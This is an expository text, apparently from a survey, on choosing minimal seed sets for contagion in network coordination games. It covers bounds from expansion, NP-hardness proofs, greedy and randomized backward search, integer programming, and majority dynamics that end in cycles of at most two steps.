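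The proof numbers the players using an infinite version of the adoption order. If every player after some point has at least a share $\alpha$ of its neighbours earlier in the order, then seeding the players up to that point leads everyone to adopt at any threshold up to $\alpha$. Suppose all far-away players have roughly a share $\alpha$ of their neighbours earlier in the order, with $\alpha$ below 1/2. Each layer of players then has more links outwards than inwards, by a factor of about $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$, so the number of links between successive layers grows by that factor. Because the number of neighbours per player is bounded, the number of players must also grow exponentially. This contradicts slow growth, so $\alpha$ cannot be far below 1/2.

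Uniformity and slow growth both matter. The hierarchy is perfectly uniform, since each player except the one at the top has one superior and $k$ subordinates, but it grows exponentially and its contagion threshold is only $1/(k+1)$. The square lattice with nearest neighbours grows slowly but isn't uniform. The players at a given distance from a starting player form a diamond, and those at its four tips have one neighbour closer to the start while the others have two.

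Contagion can occur even when the number of players within reach grows exponentially. Morris combines a line, on which everyone knows, say, the 100 players on either side, with a hierarchy in which everyone also has three subordinates. The hierarchy produces the exponential growth, but each player still has at most 204 neighbours. If we number the players outwards along the line, at least 100 of each player's neighbours come earlier, so the contagion threshold is at least 100/204, or about 0.49. A few long-distance links lower the threshold only slightly if most links are local.

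This may be closer to real acquaintance networks than either extreme. Morris cites an experiment by Stanley Milgram in which the median distance between two Americans was five steps. The country then had about 200 million people, with perhaps 500 acquaintances each. If acquaintances never overlapped, more than half the population would be within three steps of any one person. If everyone stood in a circle and knew only the 250 nearest people on each side, the median distance would be 200,000 steps.

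Every group in a finite network is finite, so knowing that a seed group is finite is of little use there. In *Strategic diffusion in networks through contagion*, Opolot and Azomahou therefore look for the highest threshold at which an action spreads from any group made up of a player and everyone within two steps of that player. Such a group can have as few as three members, however large the network is. If the game's threshold is no higher than the one they look for, the smallest such group is enough in any sufficiently large connected network.

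### Networks that are hard to cut in half

Slow spread needs a counterpart for finite networks, and boundary links provide one. Under weak majority, an adoption never increases their number, so $s$ seeds with at most $D$ neighbours each never have more than $sD$ boundary links. If a set of at most $n/2$ seeds succeeds, there is a moment when exactly half of the players have adopted (for even $n$). So if every way of splitting the network into two halves cuts at least $C$ links, then

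$$s \ge \frac{C}{D}.$$

Cutting two links splits a ring, so the bound is one seed. Splitting a complete network cuts $n^2/4$ links, which gives a bound of slightly more than $n/4$. The bound is not always good, since cutting one link splits the eight-player network, but it applies to weak majority with an even number of neighbours, where the earlier count gave no bound.

It is most useful for *expanders*, networks in which every large group has many links to the rest. Coja-Oghlan, Feige and colleagues (2013), in *Contagious Sets in Expanders*, measure expansion by a number $\lambda$, the second-largest eigenvalue, in absolute value, of the matrix that has a 1 for each linked pair of players and 0 elsewhere. A smaller $\lambda$ means that links are spread more evenly. If everyone has $d$ neighbours, a standard inequality says that a group of $g$ players has between $(d-\lambda)g(n-g)/n$ and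 $(d+\lambda)g(n-g)/n$ links to the rest of the network. Any split into halves therefore cuts at least $(d-\lambda)n/4$ links, and so

$$s \ge \frac{n}{4}\left(1-\frac{\lambda}{d}\right).$$

In large random networks where each player has $d$ neighbours, $\lambda$ is close to $2\sqrt{d-1}$. When $d = 4$, at least 3.3% of the players must therefore be seeds under weak majority. A ring with the same tie rule needs one seed, whatever its size.

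For large $d$, we can also use the upper limit on the seeds' own boundary links. At least $(d-\lambda)n/4$ of them must be present when half the network has adopted, and they can't have increased since the start, so

$$\frac{s}{n}\left(1-\frac{s}{n}\right) \ge \frac{d-\lambda}{4(d+\lambda)}.$$

As $\lambda/d$ shrinks, the right-hand side approaches 1/4, which forces $s/n$ towards 1/2. In a large random network where each player has 1,000 neighbours, the smallest seed set contains almost a third of the players. Since half of the players are always enough under weak majority, well-mixed networks with many links are close to the worst case. Como and colleagues expected well-connected random networks to need a constant share of players as seeds, as complete networks do. The inequality proves this for those in which everyone has the same number of neighbours.

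Giving each player many neighbours does not by itself make a few seeds insufficient. If $n$ players form a ring and each is linked to the $d/2$ nearest players on either side, a block of $d/2$ consecutive seeds wins over everyone at any $n$, because the next player along always has half of its neighbours behind it, all on 1. But the seeds have to be together. *Majority bootstrap percolation on the permutahedron and other high-dimensional graphs* (2025) studies seeds placed at random in the majority game. When everyone has the same number of neighbours and the network is small compared with an exponential in that number, random seeds have to make up nearly half of the players.

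### Random networks with few neighbours each

Guggiola and Semerjian estimated the smallest seed sets for large random networks in which every player has the same number of neighbours. They used the cavity method, a technique from statistical physics that relies on such networks looking like trees around almost every player. The table gives their results as shares of all players, along with the lower bound from counting links and the share needed when seeds are placed at random.

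| Neighbours and rule | Bound from counting links | Smallest seed set | Random seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, either majority | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 4, weak majority | none | 4.6% | 11.1% |
| 4, strict majority | 33.3% | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| 5, either majority | 16.7% | 16.7% | 27.5% |
| 6, weak majority | none | 7.6% | 16.5% |
| 6, strict majority | 25% | 25% | 39.7% |
| 7, either majority | 12.5% | 15.0% | 26.9% |

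In four of the seven rows, the smallest seed set matches the bound from counting links. That bound is proved for every network, so these rows relied on the cavity method only for the claim that random networks attain it. Bau, Wormald and Zhou had already proved this claim for three neighbours, where the smallest set almost always has exactly $(n+2)/4$ players, rounded up. For four neighbours under strict majority, they conjectured $(n+1)/3$, rounded up, and Lichev and Mitsche proved in 2020 that the seeds' share of players approaches one third. For five neighbours, and for six under strict majority, the match is still a prediction.

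In their proof for four neighbours, Lichev and Mitsche build an efficient seed set by choosing seeds with no links between them while keeping the non-seeds connected to one another. When the set has almost $n/3$ players, their links make up almost $4n/3$ of the network's $2n$ links. The remaining $2n/3$ players then have only slightly more links among themselves than a tree would have, and a few extra seeds break the remaining cycles.

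The other three values are also predictions, and they may be slightly too low because Guggiola and Semerjian expect the method to give lower bounds in those cases. The 4.6% for four neighbours under weak majority is at least consistent with the 3.3% that follows from the difficulty of cutting the network in half.

A deadline increases the number of seeds needed. When each player has three neighbours, Guggiola and Semerjian estimate that 42.4% of the players must be seeds if everyone else has to adopt in one round, 32.6% if there are two rounds, and 28.9% if there are three. Without a deadline, 25% are enough.

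### When good connections help

Most work on expanders has each player wait for a fixed number of adopters instead of a share of its neighbours, and under that rule expansion reduces the number of seeds needed. If everyone needs two adopters, the random-order bound is $2n/(d+1)$, and a network made of separate complete groups of $d+1$ players needs that many. Coja-Oghlan and his co-authors prove that on the order of $n/d^2$ seeds are enough when $\lambda$ is at most a constant times $\sqrt d$, as it is for most networks in which everyone has $d$ neighbours. That many are also enough when the network's shortest cycle is longer than about $2\log\log d$. Some networks that meet both conditions need almost as many, so the bound can't be improved by much.

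The reason is that adoption can amplify itself when a player needs only two adopting neighbours. Suppose each of a player's $d$ neighbours is on 1 independently with a small probability $p$. There are about $d^2/2$ pairs of neighbours, so the player sees two adopters with probability about $d^2p^2/2$, which is greater than $p$ once $p$ exceeds $2/d^2$. Above that threshold, each step makes adoption more likely, provided that the neighbours' own neighbourhoods hardly overlap. In the majority game, the player would need $d/2$ adopters, and adoption would not spread from a small $p$. Coja-Oghlan and colleagues point out that the connections that protect a network against isolated failures may therefore expose it to cascading ones.

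*Contagious Sets in Random Graphs* (2016) sharpens the result for random networks in which each pair of players is linked with the same probability. If players have $d$ neighbours on average and each needs two adopters, the smallest seed set typically has on the order of $n/(d^2\log d)$ players. If each player needs $r$ adopters, $d^2$ becomes $d^{r/(r-1)}$, so having many neighbours helps less as $r$ grows. When $r=2$ and the average number of neighbours exceeds a constant times $\sqrt{n/\log n}$, two well-chosen seeds are typically enough for the whole network.

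## How can the smallest seed set be found?

Testing one seed set takes a single pass over the links, but a network has too many sets to test them all. With 100 players there are about $5\times 10^{20}$ ways to choose 20 seeds, and a computer that tested a billion of them per second would need 17,000 years. A good search skips most of these sets, but probably no search can skip enough of them on every network.

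Como and colleagues (2022) prove that deciding whether a network has a sufficient set of at most $s$ seeds is NP-complete, even in the majority game with weak majority. A fast method for any NP-complete problem would give a fast method for all of them and prove that P = NP, which few computer scientists expect. According to *Some Results on the Target Set Selection Problem* (2011), Peleg showed in 2002 that the majority version is at least this hard.

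### A logic puzzle built out of players

The proof by Como and colleagues starts from 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses. Each clause specifies a value, true or false, for each of three variables, and is satisfied when at least one of them has its specified value. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of values satisfies every clause.

Given a formula with $s-1$ variables and $m$ clauses, the proof builds a network in which $s$ seeds are enough exactly when such an assignment exists. Each variable gets two linked players, one for "true" and one for "false". Each clause gets a player linked to the players for the three values that would satisfy it. A common player $z$ is linked to every clause player. The remaining players are leaves, which have a single neighbour and serve only to raise the number of adopters that other players need.

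| Player | Neighbours | Adopters needed |
|---|---|---|
| Value accepted by $c$ clauses | its partner, $c$ clause players, $c$ leaves | $c+1$ of $2c+1$ |
| Clause | three values, $z$ | 2 of 4 |
| Common player $z$ | $m$ clause players, $m+1$ leaves | $m+1$ of $2m+1$ |
| Leaf | one | 1 of 1 |

Suppose an assignment satisfies the formula. We seed $z$ and the chosen value of each variable, which makes $s$ seeds. Every clause player then adopts, because at least two of its four neighbours have adopted, including $z$ and a chosen value. Each value that we did not choose then has its partner and all $c$ of its clause players on 1, which is just enough for it to adopt, and the leaves adopt after that.

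Conversely, suppose some $s$ seeds suffice. Each pair of values forms a blocking group with its leaves, and so does $z$ with its leaves. These $s$ groups don't overlap, so each contains exactly one seed and no clause player is a seed. If a seed is a leaf, we can move it to the leaf's only neighbour, and the leaf will adopt at once. The seeds are now $z$ and one value of each variable. An unseeded value adopts only after all of its clause players have, so it can't help them adopt. Each clause player therefore had a seeded value among its neighbours, so the seeded values satisfy the formula.

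Suppose there are three variables and two clauses. The first clause is satisfied if $x_1$, $x_2$ or $x_3$ is true, and the second if $x_1$ is false, $x_2$ is false or $x_3$ is true. The network has 18 players and 20 links. Seeding $z$, "$x_1$ true", "$x_2$ false" and "$x_3$ false" brings every player to 1. If we seed "$x_2$ true" instead of "$x_2$ false", the second clause's player has only one neighbor on 1, $z$, so it stays on 0, as do the players for the three unseeded values.

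Only the clause players can face a tie in this construction, and adding a second common player with its own $m+1$ leaves removes those ties. Each clause player then has five neighbours and needs three adopters. Two of these are the common players, so the third must still be a seeded value. The same argument works with $s+1$ seeds, and because every player now has an odd number of neighbours, it also proves hardness under strict majority.

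### Approximate answers

One might settle for a seed set that is, say, at most ten times too large. Chen proved in 2008 that even this is out of reach in general. Unless every NP-complete problem has a method only slightly slower than polynomial time, no fast method always comes within a factor of

$$2^{\log^{1-\delta} n}$$

of the smallest set, for any fixed $\delta > 0$. This factor grows faster than any power of $\log n$. Chen's abstract states that the result continues to hold under majority thresholds, and Bazgan, Chopin and colleagues (2014), in *Parameterized Inapproximability of Target Set Selection and Generalizations*, specify that this means a threshold of half of each player's neighbours, which is the weak majority rule.

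Majority thresholds don't make the problem easier, because a majority game can reproduce any other thresholds with one extra seed. Suppose a player with $d$ neighbours should need $t$ of them to adopt. If $t$ is more than half of $d$, we attach $2t-d$ leaves to the player, so that $t$ is exactly half of its neighbours. If $t$ is less than half, we attach $d-2t$ helpers, each also linked to a common player. Seeding the common player makes all the helpers adopt on ties. The original player now needs $d-t$ of its $2d-2t$ neighbours, and $d-2t$ of these are helpers, so it needs $t$ of its original neighbours. We give the common player enough leaves that its group always requires a seed, so the smallest set grows by exactly one.

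If the smallest seed set has $k$ players, searching all sets of that size takes on the order of $n^k$ tests. Bazgan and colleagues studied methods whose running time may grow very fast with $k$ but grows only modestly with $n$. They also prove that no such method can guarantee a seed set whose size is bounded by a fixed function of $k$, however fast that function grows, unless two classes of problems that researchers believe to be different are the same.

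The proof treats players as parts of an electronic circuit. A player who adopts only when all of its inputs do acts as an "and" gate, and one who needs a single input acts as an "or" gate. Because network links go both ways and circuit signals must travel one way, the proof builds a one-way link from four players in a ring, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$. The sender is linked to $a$ and the receiver to $c$. Players $a$, $b$ and $d$ each need one adopting neighbor, and $c$ needs two. If the sender adopts, $a$ follows, then $b$ and $d$, and then $c$, which passes the action to the receiver. If the receiver adopts first, $c$ has only one adopting neighbor, so the action doesn't spread back to the sender. Choosing the fewest seeds then amounts to finding the fewest inputs that switch the circuit on, and others had already proved the same kind of hardness for that problem.

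The best general guarantee is correspondingly poor. *Target Set Selection for Conservative Populations* (2019) describes as folklore a guarantee of finding a seed set within a factor on the order of $n/\log n$ of the smallest. One way to achieve this is to divide the players into $\log_2 n$ groups of roughly equal size and test all $n$ unions of groups. One union consists of exactly the groups that contain a member of the smallest seed set, and it is sufficient because adding seeds never prevents consensus. With 1,024 players, there are ten groups of about 102 players and 1,024 tests. The guarantee is then better than seeding half of the players only if the smallest set has at most four or five seeds.

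According to the same paper, the ratio can be this bad only when the smallest set is tiny, because seeding all $n$ players uses $n/s$ times as many seeds as a smallest set of size $s$. A strict-majority threshold often rules out tiny sets. If everyone has the same number of neighbours and a threshold of 0.6, counting links shows that at least a sixth of the players must be seeds, so seeding everyone uses at most six times as many seeds as necessary. Ackerman and colleagues use this argument to get a constant-factor guarantee for any fixed threshold above 1/2 when players have similar numbers of neighbours. They also note that the guarantee disappears when those numbers vary widely.

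### Networks with an exact solution

In a tree, one pass from the bottom to the top finds a smallest set. Pick any player as the root, so that every other player has one parent, the neighbour on the way to the root. Starting with the players furthest from the root, count for each player the children that will adopt without its help, including any that are already seeds. If the player needs $t$ adopters, there are three cases:

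- With $t$ or more such children, it adopts without its parent.
- With exactly $t-1$, it waits for its parent.
- With fewer, it becomes a seed.

The root has no parent to wait for, so it becomes a seed whenever it has fewer than $t$ such children.

This procedure uses as few seeds as possible. Each new seed forms a group with the children waiting for it, the children waiting for those, and so on. Each member has too few neighbours outside the group to adopt, so the group is blocking and must contain a seed. The groups of different seeds don't overlap, so no set can have fewer seeds. This argument also proves the rule in *Minimum Contagious Sets in Trees with Degree-Proportional Thresholds* that the number of seeds a tree needs equals the largest number of non-overlapping connected blocking groups it contains. In the binary tree with ten levels, the bottom players wait, the 256 players above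 them become seeds, and everyone higher up adopts without being seeded.

Many networks are close to being trees, and *treewidth* measures how close. It is 1 for a tree, 2 for a ring, $m$ for an $m \times m$ grid and $n-1$ for a complete network. *Whom to befriend to influence people* (2016) cites a method that finds a smallest seed set in time $n^{O(w)}$ on networks of treewidth $w$. Such methods cut the network at small groups of players and work through it piece by piece. For each player at a cut, they must record how many of its neighbours on the side already processed have adopted. With $w$ such players, the number of combinations grows like $n^w$.

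That record is much shorter if nobody needs many adopters, since counts above a player's threshold make no difference. *Target set selection with maximum activation time* (2020) reports that with constant thresholds, the exponent of $n$ no longer depends on the treewidth. *Target Set Selection Parameterized by Clique-Width and Maximum Threshold* (Hartmann, 2017) extends this to networks of small clique-width, a measure that is also low for some dense networks, including complete ones. But in the majority game, a low maximum threshold means that nobody has many neighbours, so a tree-like network with a few large hubs is still hard for these methods unless it is actually a tree.

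### Adding the best next seed

A, simple shortcut is to add seeds one at a time, each time picking the player who produces the most new adopters. This greedy method has a performance guarantee when gains diminish, meaning that a seed never adds more to a larger set than it would have added to a smaller one. In the majority game, gains do not always diminish, as the eight-player network showed. In a complete network of four players, for example, everyone needs two adopters, so the first seed converts nobody, but adding a second converts both remaining players.

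Kempe and colleagues avoid this by drawing each player's threshold at random between 0 and 1. The same network then behaves quite differently:

| Seeds in a complete network of four | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopters, majority rule | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Average number of adopters, random thresholds | 2.89 | 3.78 | 4 |

With random thresholds, the first seed adds 2.89 adopters on average, the second 0.89 and the third 0.22. The gains shrink because a random threshold has the same effect as letting each player pick one neighbour at random and adopt if that neighbour does. Once everyone has picked, each seed converts a fixed group of players, those whose chain of picks leads to it. A later seed adds only the players in its group whom earlier seeds have not reached, and their number falls as the number of earlier seeds grows.

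Diminishing gains make greedy choice work. Suppose the best placement of $k$ seeds reaches a certain average number of players. Adding all $k$ of them to the current set would close the remaining gap, so at least one of them closes $1/k$ of it. After $k$ greedy choices the gap is at most $(1-1/k)^k$ of its original size, which is less than $1/e$. The greedy set therefore reaches at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible average. (Estimating the averages by simulation costs slightly more.)

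With fixed thresholds, greedy choice can fail badly. For example, suppose a network has two hubs, $p$ and $q$, and 100 middle players, each linked to both hubs and to two leaves of its own, for a total of 302 players. Seeding the two hubs is enough under weak majority, because every middle player then has two adopters among its four neighbours. But a hub on its own converts nobody, while a middle player converts its two leaves, so the greedy method keeps picking middle players. Once it has seeded 50 of them, the hubs adopt on a tie and everyone else follows. The greedy method therefore uses 50 seeds when two are enough, and this ratio grows without bound as the network gets more middle players.

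Picking the players with the most neighbours would have found the two hubs immediately, but this rule can also fail. In the eight-player network, it first picks the bridge players a4 and b1, who have four neighbours each. They convert nobody, and each group still needs another seed, so the rule uses four seeds instead of three.

### Searching backwards at random

Durand and colleagues approach the problem from the other end. Their search starts with everyone as a seed and tries to shrink the set, so that it has a sufficient set in hand at every moment. Pure shrinking can get stuck, as it does on the ring of four with two opposite seeds, so the search occasionally puts a seed back. Each step works as follows:

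1. Pick one of the $n$ players at random.
2. If fewer than half of its neighbours are in the current set, do nothing.
3. Otherwise, drop the player if it is a seed. If it is not, add it with a small probability $\varepsilon$.

The set always remains sufficient, because a dropped player would adopt again at once and extra seeds never do harm.

In the long run, the search visits each sufficient set $S$ with probability

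$$\pi(S) = \frac{\varepsilon^{|S|}}{K},$$

where $|S|$ is the number of seeds and $K$ is the sum of $\varepsilon^{|S|}$ over all sufficient sets. To prove this, compare a set $S$ with the same set plus one player $x$. The search can move between the two exactly when at least half of $x$'s neighbours are in $S$, and this condition is the same in both directions. It goes down with probability $1/n$ and up with probability $\varepsilon/n$. Under the formula, the larger set is $\varepsilon$ times as likely as the smaller one, so the flow is

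$$\varepsilon^{|S|+1}\cdot\frac{1}{n} \;=\; \varepsilon^{|S|}\cdot\frac{\varepsilon}{n}$$

in each direction. Since every pair of sets balances in this way, the probabilities stay as they are from one step to the next.

The search can get from any sufficient set to any other. It can add players in the first set's adoption order until it reaches the full set, then drop players in the reverse of the second set's adoption order until only the second set remains. The distribution above is therefore the only long-run distribution. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the smallest sets take up nearly all of the probability and share it equally.

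On the ring of four, every non-empty set of players is sufficient. There are four sets with one seed, six with two, four with three and one with all four, so the long-run share of single seeds is

$$\frac{4\varepsilon}{4\varepsilon+6\varepsilon^2+4\varepsilon^3+\varepsilon^4}.$$

This is about 65% for $\varepsilon = 0.3$ and 86% for $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

The same $\varepsilon$ works much less well on larger networks, because large sets greatly outnumber small ones. On a ring of 100 players, any single player is sufficient, but with $\varepsilon = 0.3$ the search's seed set averages 23 players, and in the long run the search visits a single-seed set only about once in eight billion steps. $\varepsilon$ has to fall to roughly $1/n$ before the search spends most of its steps at single-seed sets. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, it spends 59% of them there.

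A small $\varepsilon$ also slows the search down. When the search reaches the two opposite players on the ring of four, it stays there until it puts one of the other two back. This takes $2/\varepsilon$ steps on average, or 20 steps at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 2,000 at $\varepsilon = 0.001$. In other networks the search may have to add several players before it can drop any of the old ones, and the wait then grows with a higher power of $1/\varepsilon$. The theorem about small $\varepsilon$ establishes where the search ends up but doesn't bound how long it takes to get there. Because the problem is NP-complete, a useful time bound that holds for every network is unlikely.

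To avoid the waiting, Como and colleagues run a version that skips every step in which nothing would happen. This changes the long-run probabilities, because each visit to a set now lasts one step, however long the search would have stayed there. For very small $\varepsilon$, the faster version spends half of its steps at smallest sets and half at sets with one extra seed, since every step adds or removes a player. This doesn't matter in practice, because the program reports the smallest set it has found.

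### How the random search performed

Como and colleagues tried the faster version on random networks of up to 70 players in the majority game. Each pair of players was linked with probability 0.4 in one series and $4\log n/n$, which falls as the network grows, in the other. At 70 players, the average player has about 28 neighbours in the first series and still has about 17 in the second, which was meant to be sparse. They set $\varepsilon$ to 0.3 and ran $100n^2$ steps, or 490,000 for the largest networks. On the smallest networks, where they could also test every possible set, the search found sets of the correct minimum size.

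They then chose the same number of seeds by taking the players with the most neighbours. On all but the smallest networks, only about 30% of the players ended up playing 1. They conclude that centrality does up to 70% worse than the search, but this exaggerates the difference. A set that is only a few seeds too small may convert hardly anyone, so a low count of adopters does not mean that the method needs many more seeds.

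A fairer comparison lets each method keep adding seeds until the set is sufficient. Como and colleagues also made this comparison, using random players, the best-connected players, and a method they call greedy. The greedy method picks the best-connected player who has not yet adopted, lets adoption spread until it stops, and then picks again. It doesn't look for the largest gain in adopters. The backward search beat random choice even in short runs. It did about as well as the greedy method after a number of steps on the order of $n^2$, and did better only in longer runs.

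These experiments are a modest test. The networks were small and well mixed, and in such networks the smallest seed set is a sizeable share of the players and a method has limited room to go wrong. For networks too large for exhaustive search, the experiments did not show how far the results were from the minimum. The search can, however, be stopped at any time and still give a valid seed set.

*Optimal Intervention in Non-Binary Super-Modular Games* (Messina, Como and colleagues, 2023) extends the same idea to choices with more than two levels, such as how much effort to put into a joint project. The planner sets a minimum level for each player, at a cost, and each step of the search raises or lowers one player's minimum by one level. An increase that costs $c$ more is accepted with probability $\varepsilon^c$. The method also requires that a player's payoff rise up to some best level and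 fall beyond it. Otherwise, a player at a middle level might gain by moving one step up but gain more by dropping to the bottom, and a search that checks only single steps would wrongly predict the move up.

Costs also matter when there are two actions, since a celebrity's endorsement costs more than a neighbour's. *Intervention problems in the Linear Threshold Model* (2026) defines the general problem as finding the cheapest intervention that succeeds when each player has a separate cost function and links may be weighted or one-way.

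### Integer programming and other methods

Integer programming can prove that a set is the smallest, which the random search never does. Let $s_i$ be 1 if player $i$ is a seed and 0 otherwise, and let $a_{ji}$ be 1 if $j$ is a neighbour of $i$ who adopts before $i$. The task is to minimise $\sum_i s_i$ subject to

$$\sum_{j} a_{ji} \;\ge\; t_i\,(1-s_i) \quad\text{for every player } i,$$

where $t_i$ is the number of adopters that $i$ needs. For each link, at most one of $a_{ij}$ and $a_{ji}$ may be 1, and following the links from earlier to later adopters must never lead round in a circle. Any solution contains an adoption order, so the seeds are sufficient.

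Another formulation uses the fact that a seed set is sufficient exactly when it contains a player from every blocking group. There are too many groups to list in advance, but a program can add them as needed. It finds a smallest set that contains a player from every group listed so far, then runs the sufficiency test. If the test stalls, the players left on 0 form a blocking group that contains no seed, so the program adds that group to the list and tries again. The first set to pass the test is a smallest sufficient set, because any smaller set would miss a group already on the list.

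In the eight-player network, the trios a1, a2, a3 and b2, b3, b4 are both blocking groups under weak majority, so at least two seeds are necessary. Whichever player we seed in each trio, the remaining six players form another blocking group, so a third seed is needed. On a large network, the list of groups may become very long, and each round requires solving another NP-complete problem. But a run stopped early still gives a proven lower bound to compare with the best seed set from a faster method.

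Message passing comes from the same branch of physics as Guggiola and Semerjian's predictions for random networks. For each link, the method keeps a table of how many seeds one side of the network needs if the player at that end is to adopt by a given round. It updates each table from those of neighbouring links until the tables settle. On a tree, the two sides are separate, so the result is exact. On other networks, it is an approximation that works best when short cycles are rare. Guggiola and Semerjian also tried procedures of this general type on individual random networks.

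Simpler methods build a sufficient set by some rule of thumb and then prune it. *Heuristics for Influence Maximization with Tiered Influence and Activation thresholds* (2024) proposes three such methods for a model in which each player has two thresholds. A player who reaches the first is influenced, but only one who reaches the second passes the influence on, and the aim is to influence everyone. The rule of thumb could also come from a machine-learning model trained to rank players. Adding seeds from the top of its ranking until the sufficiency test succeeds would produce a valid set, even if the model had no guarantee. How close that set came to the smallest would depend on whether new networks resembled those in the training data.

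### Seeding from network statistics alone

All these methods require knowing who is linked to whom, but a firm may know only how many contacts people tend to have and how reluctant they are. Messina, Cianfanelli and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Seeding in Large-Scale Super-Modular Network Games*, choose seeds using this kind of information. They sort players into types by how many others they watch, how many watch them, how many adopters they need and what they cost to seed. They then choose what share of each type to seed. The goal is slightly weaker than consensus, because a small share of players may remain on 0.

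Suppose, for example, that everyone watches three randomly chosen people, is watched by three, and adopts once two of the three have. The planner seeds a share $\sigma$ of the players at random. If a share $z$ of all links point to adopters, then after the next round the share is about

$$\phi(z) = \sigma + (1-\sigma)(3z^2-2z^3),$$

since $3z^2-2z^3$ is the probability that at least two of three people have adopted. The spread continues as long as $\phi(z)$ is greater than $z$. The tightest point is $z = 1/4$, where the condition becomes $\sigma > 1/9$. So seeding slightly more than 11% of the players is enough.

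With many types, $\phi$ and the cost are still linear functions of the shares to be seeded, so finding the lowest-cost plan is a linear program. Computers solve linear programs quickly, but this one has a constraint for each of the infinitely many values of $z$. Messina and colleagues replace these with a finite grid of values and a safety margin, and prove that the cost approaches the optimum as the grid becomes finer. The size of the program doesn't depend on the number of players. The plan's probability of success approaches 1 as the network grows, provided that the links are random apart from the given statistics.

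That proviso covers one-way links, but two-way links can change the answer substantially. If links are two-way, a player who is still on 0 gets no help from a neighbour who is waiting for that player. The neighbour switches to 1 only if both of their other neighbours are on 1, so the formula becomes $\sigma + (1-\sigma)z^2$, and random seeds now have to make up half of the players. If the planner seeds only a ninth of them, the spread stops with about 15% of the players on 1. The effect should be weaker where players have many neighbours, because a single neighbour then makes little difference.

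Messina and colleagues tested their method on the trust network of the review site Epinions, which has 26,588 players and 100,120 two-way links. They randomly gave each player a threshold of 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4 and allowed 10% of the players to remain on 0. The program's seeds led almost everyone to adopt, even though the theory doesn't cover this network.

Two details make the test less demanding than it looks. First, the number of adopters a player needs is rounded down, so players with one neighbour, and some with two or three, need none and adopt without being seeded. In the majority game, all of these players would need at least one neighbour to adopt first. Second, the safety margin in the proof grows exponentially with the largest number of neighbours any player has. With the 10,000 grid values used for Epinions, the margin exceeds 1 once any player has ten neighbours, and $\phi(z)-z$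 can never be that large. The computation must therefore have used a smaller margin than the guarantee requires.

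## What if the seeds are not held fixed?

So far the seeds have stayed on 1 whatever their neighbours did. In practice, someone who receives a free sample may give it up if no friends join in. In research on dynamic monopolies, the initial adopters can therefore revise their actions like everyone else. Usually all players also revise at once, which is a separate change. We call players who start on 1 but may switch back *starters*, and reserve "seeds" for players whom an outsider holds on 1.

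Take the star with four outer players, and suppose that only the centre starts on 1 and that tied players keep their current action.

| | Centre held on 1 | Centre free to switch |
|---|---|---|
| One random player moves at a time | Everyone adopts | Everyone adopts with probability 3/5 |
| All players move at once | Everyone adopts in one round | Centre and outer players swap actions forever |

When players move one at a time, a free centre stays on 1 only if at least two outer players move before it does. The first of the five to move is an outer player with probability 4/5, and one of the other three outer players then moves before the centre with probability 3/4, so the probability that at least two move before it is 3/5. If the centre moves sooner, it drops to 0 and the whole star ends on 0. When all players move at once, the centre copies the outer players while they copy the centre,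 so the star never settles.

### Simultaneous moves with permanent seeds

Suppose that the seeds are permanent, everyone else starts on 0, and ties favour adoption. Then the set of adopters never shrinks, even when all players move simultaneously. Nobody can drop back in the first round, because the only adopters are seeds. If nobody drops back in one round, every player sees at least as many adopters in the next round as it did before, so by monotonicity everyone who has just chosen 1 chooses it again.

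Each round therefore combines several steps of the sufficiency test. The order of the switches doesn't affect who ends up adopting, so simultaneous play ends with the same adopters as the test. In the eight-player network with seeds a1, a2 and b2, players a3 and a4 adopt in the first round, b1 in the second, and b3 and b4 in the third.

A sufficient seed set still brings everyone to 1 if some non-seeds start there too, because extra adopters never make 1 less attractive.

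### Why free play ends in a cycle of at most two steps

The swapping star is an example of a more general pattern. *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* (2020) notes that all players switch in every round if they form two groups with links only between the groups, and the groups start on opposite actions. Under the majority rule with two-way links, cycles longer than two rounds are impossible. This is the result of Goles and Olivos mentioned earlier, which Poljak and Sůra proved independently.

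The proof needs a new potential, because the number of agreeing links can fall when everyone moves at once. Write the actions as +1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0, and let $x_i(t)$ be player $i$'s action in round $t$. The new potential compares each player's present action with its neighbours' previous ones:

$$\Psi_t = \sum_{\text{links } ij} \bigl[x_i(t)\,x_j(t-1) + x_j(t)\,x_i(t-1)\bigr].$$

Let $h_i(t)$ be the sum of the actions of $i$'s neighbours in round $t$. Collecting the terms by player gives $\Psi_{t+1} = \sum_i x_i(t+1)\,h_i(t)$. Because links go both ways, we can also write $\Psi_t = \sum_i x_i(t-1)\,h_i(t)$. Subtracting the second from the first gives

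$$\Psi_{t+1} - \Psi_t = \sum_i \bigl[x_i(t+1) - x_i(t-1)\bigr]\,h_i(t).$$

Suppose first that everyone has an odd number of neighbours, so that $h_i(t)$ is never zero. The majority rule gives $x_i(t+1)$ the same sign as $h_i(t)$. A player's term is therefore zero if its action is the same as two rounds earlier, and at least 2 otherwise. So $\Psi$ never falls, and if it stays the same, the network is in the same state as two rounds earlier. From then on, it either stays in that state or alternates between two states.

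This also limits how long play can take to reach its final pattern. After the first round, $\Psi$ is at least $n$, because each player contributes at least 1. With $m$ links, $\Psi$ can't exceed $2m$. Each rise is at least 2, so there are at most $m - n/2$ rises. The survey *Opinion Exchange Dynamics* (2014) gives the slightly looser limit of $m$ rounds.

Benjamini, Chan and colleagues (2014), in *Convergence, unanimity and disagreement in majority dynamics on unimodular graphs*, handle ties by adding a link from a player to itself if it has an even number of neighbours. The player's own action then breaks a tie but can't overturn a majority, so adding the link is equivalent to having the player keep its action at a tie. The proof needs no changes.

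Other thresholds need a correction term. Haslegrave and Cannings (2016), in *Majority dynamics with one nonconformist*, let player $i$ adopt when at least $r_i$ neighbours have adopted. They count the links from present adopters to previous adopters, then subtract $r_i - \tfrac12$ for each adopter in each of the two rounds. The number of adopting neighbours is whole, so it never equals $r_i - \tfrac12$ and ties cannot arise. This version covers both games where ties always go to 1 and games with permanent seeds, who are players with $r_i = 0$.

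In the swapping star, every link contributes its maximum of 2 to $\Psi$, although no two linked players ever agree. A high $\Psi$ therefore indicates that play is repeating, not that the players are close to consensus.

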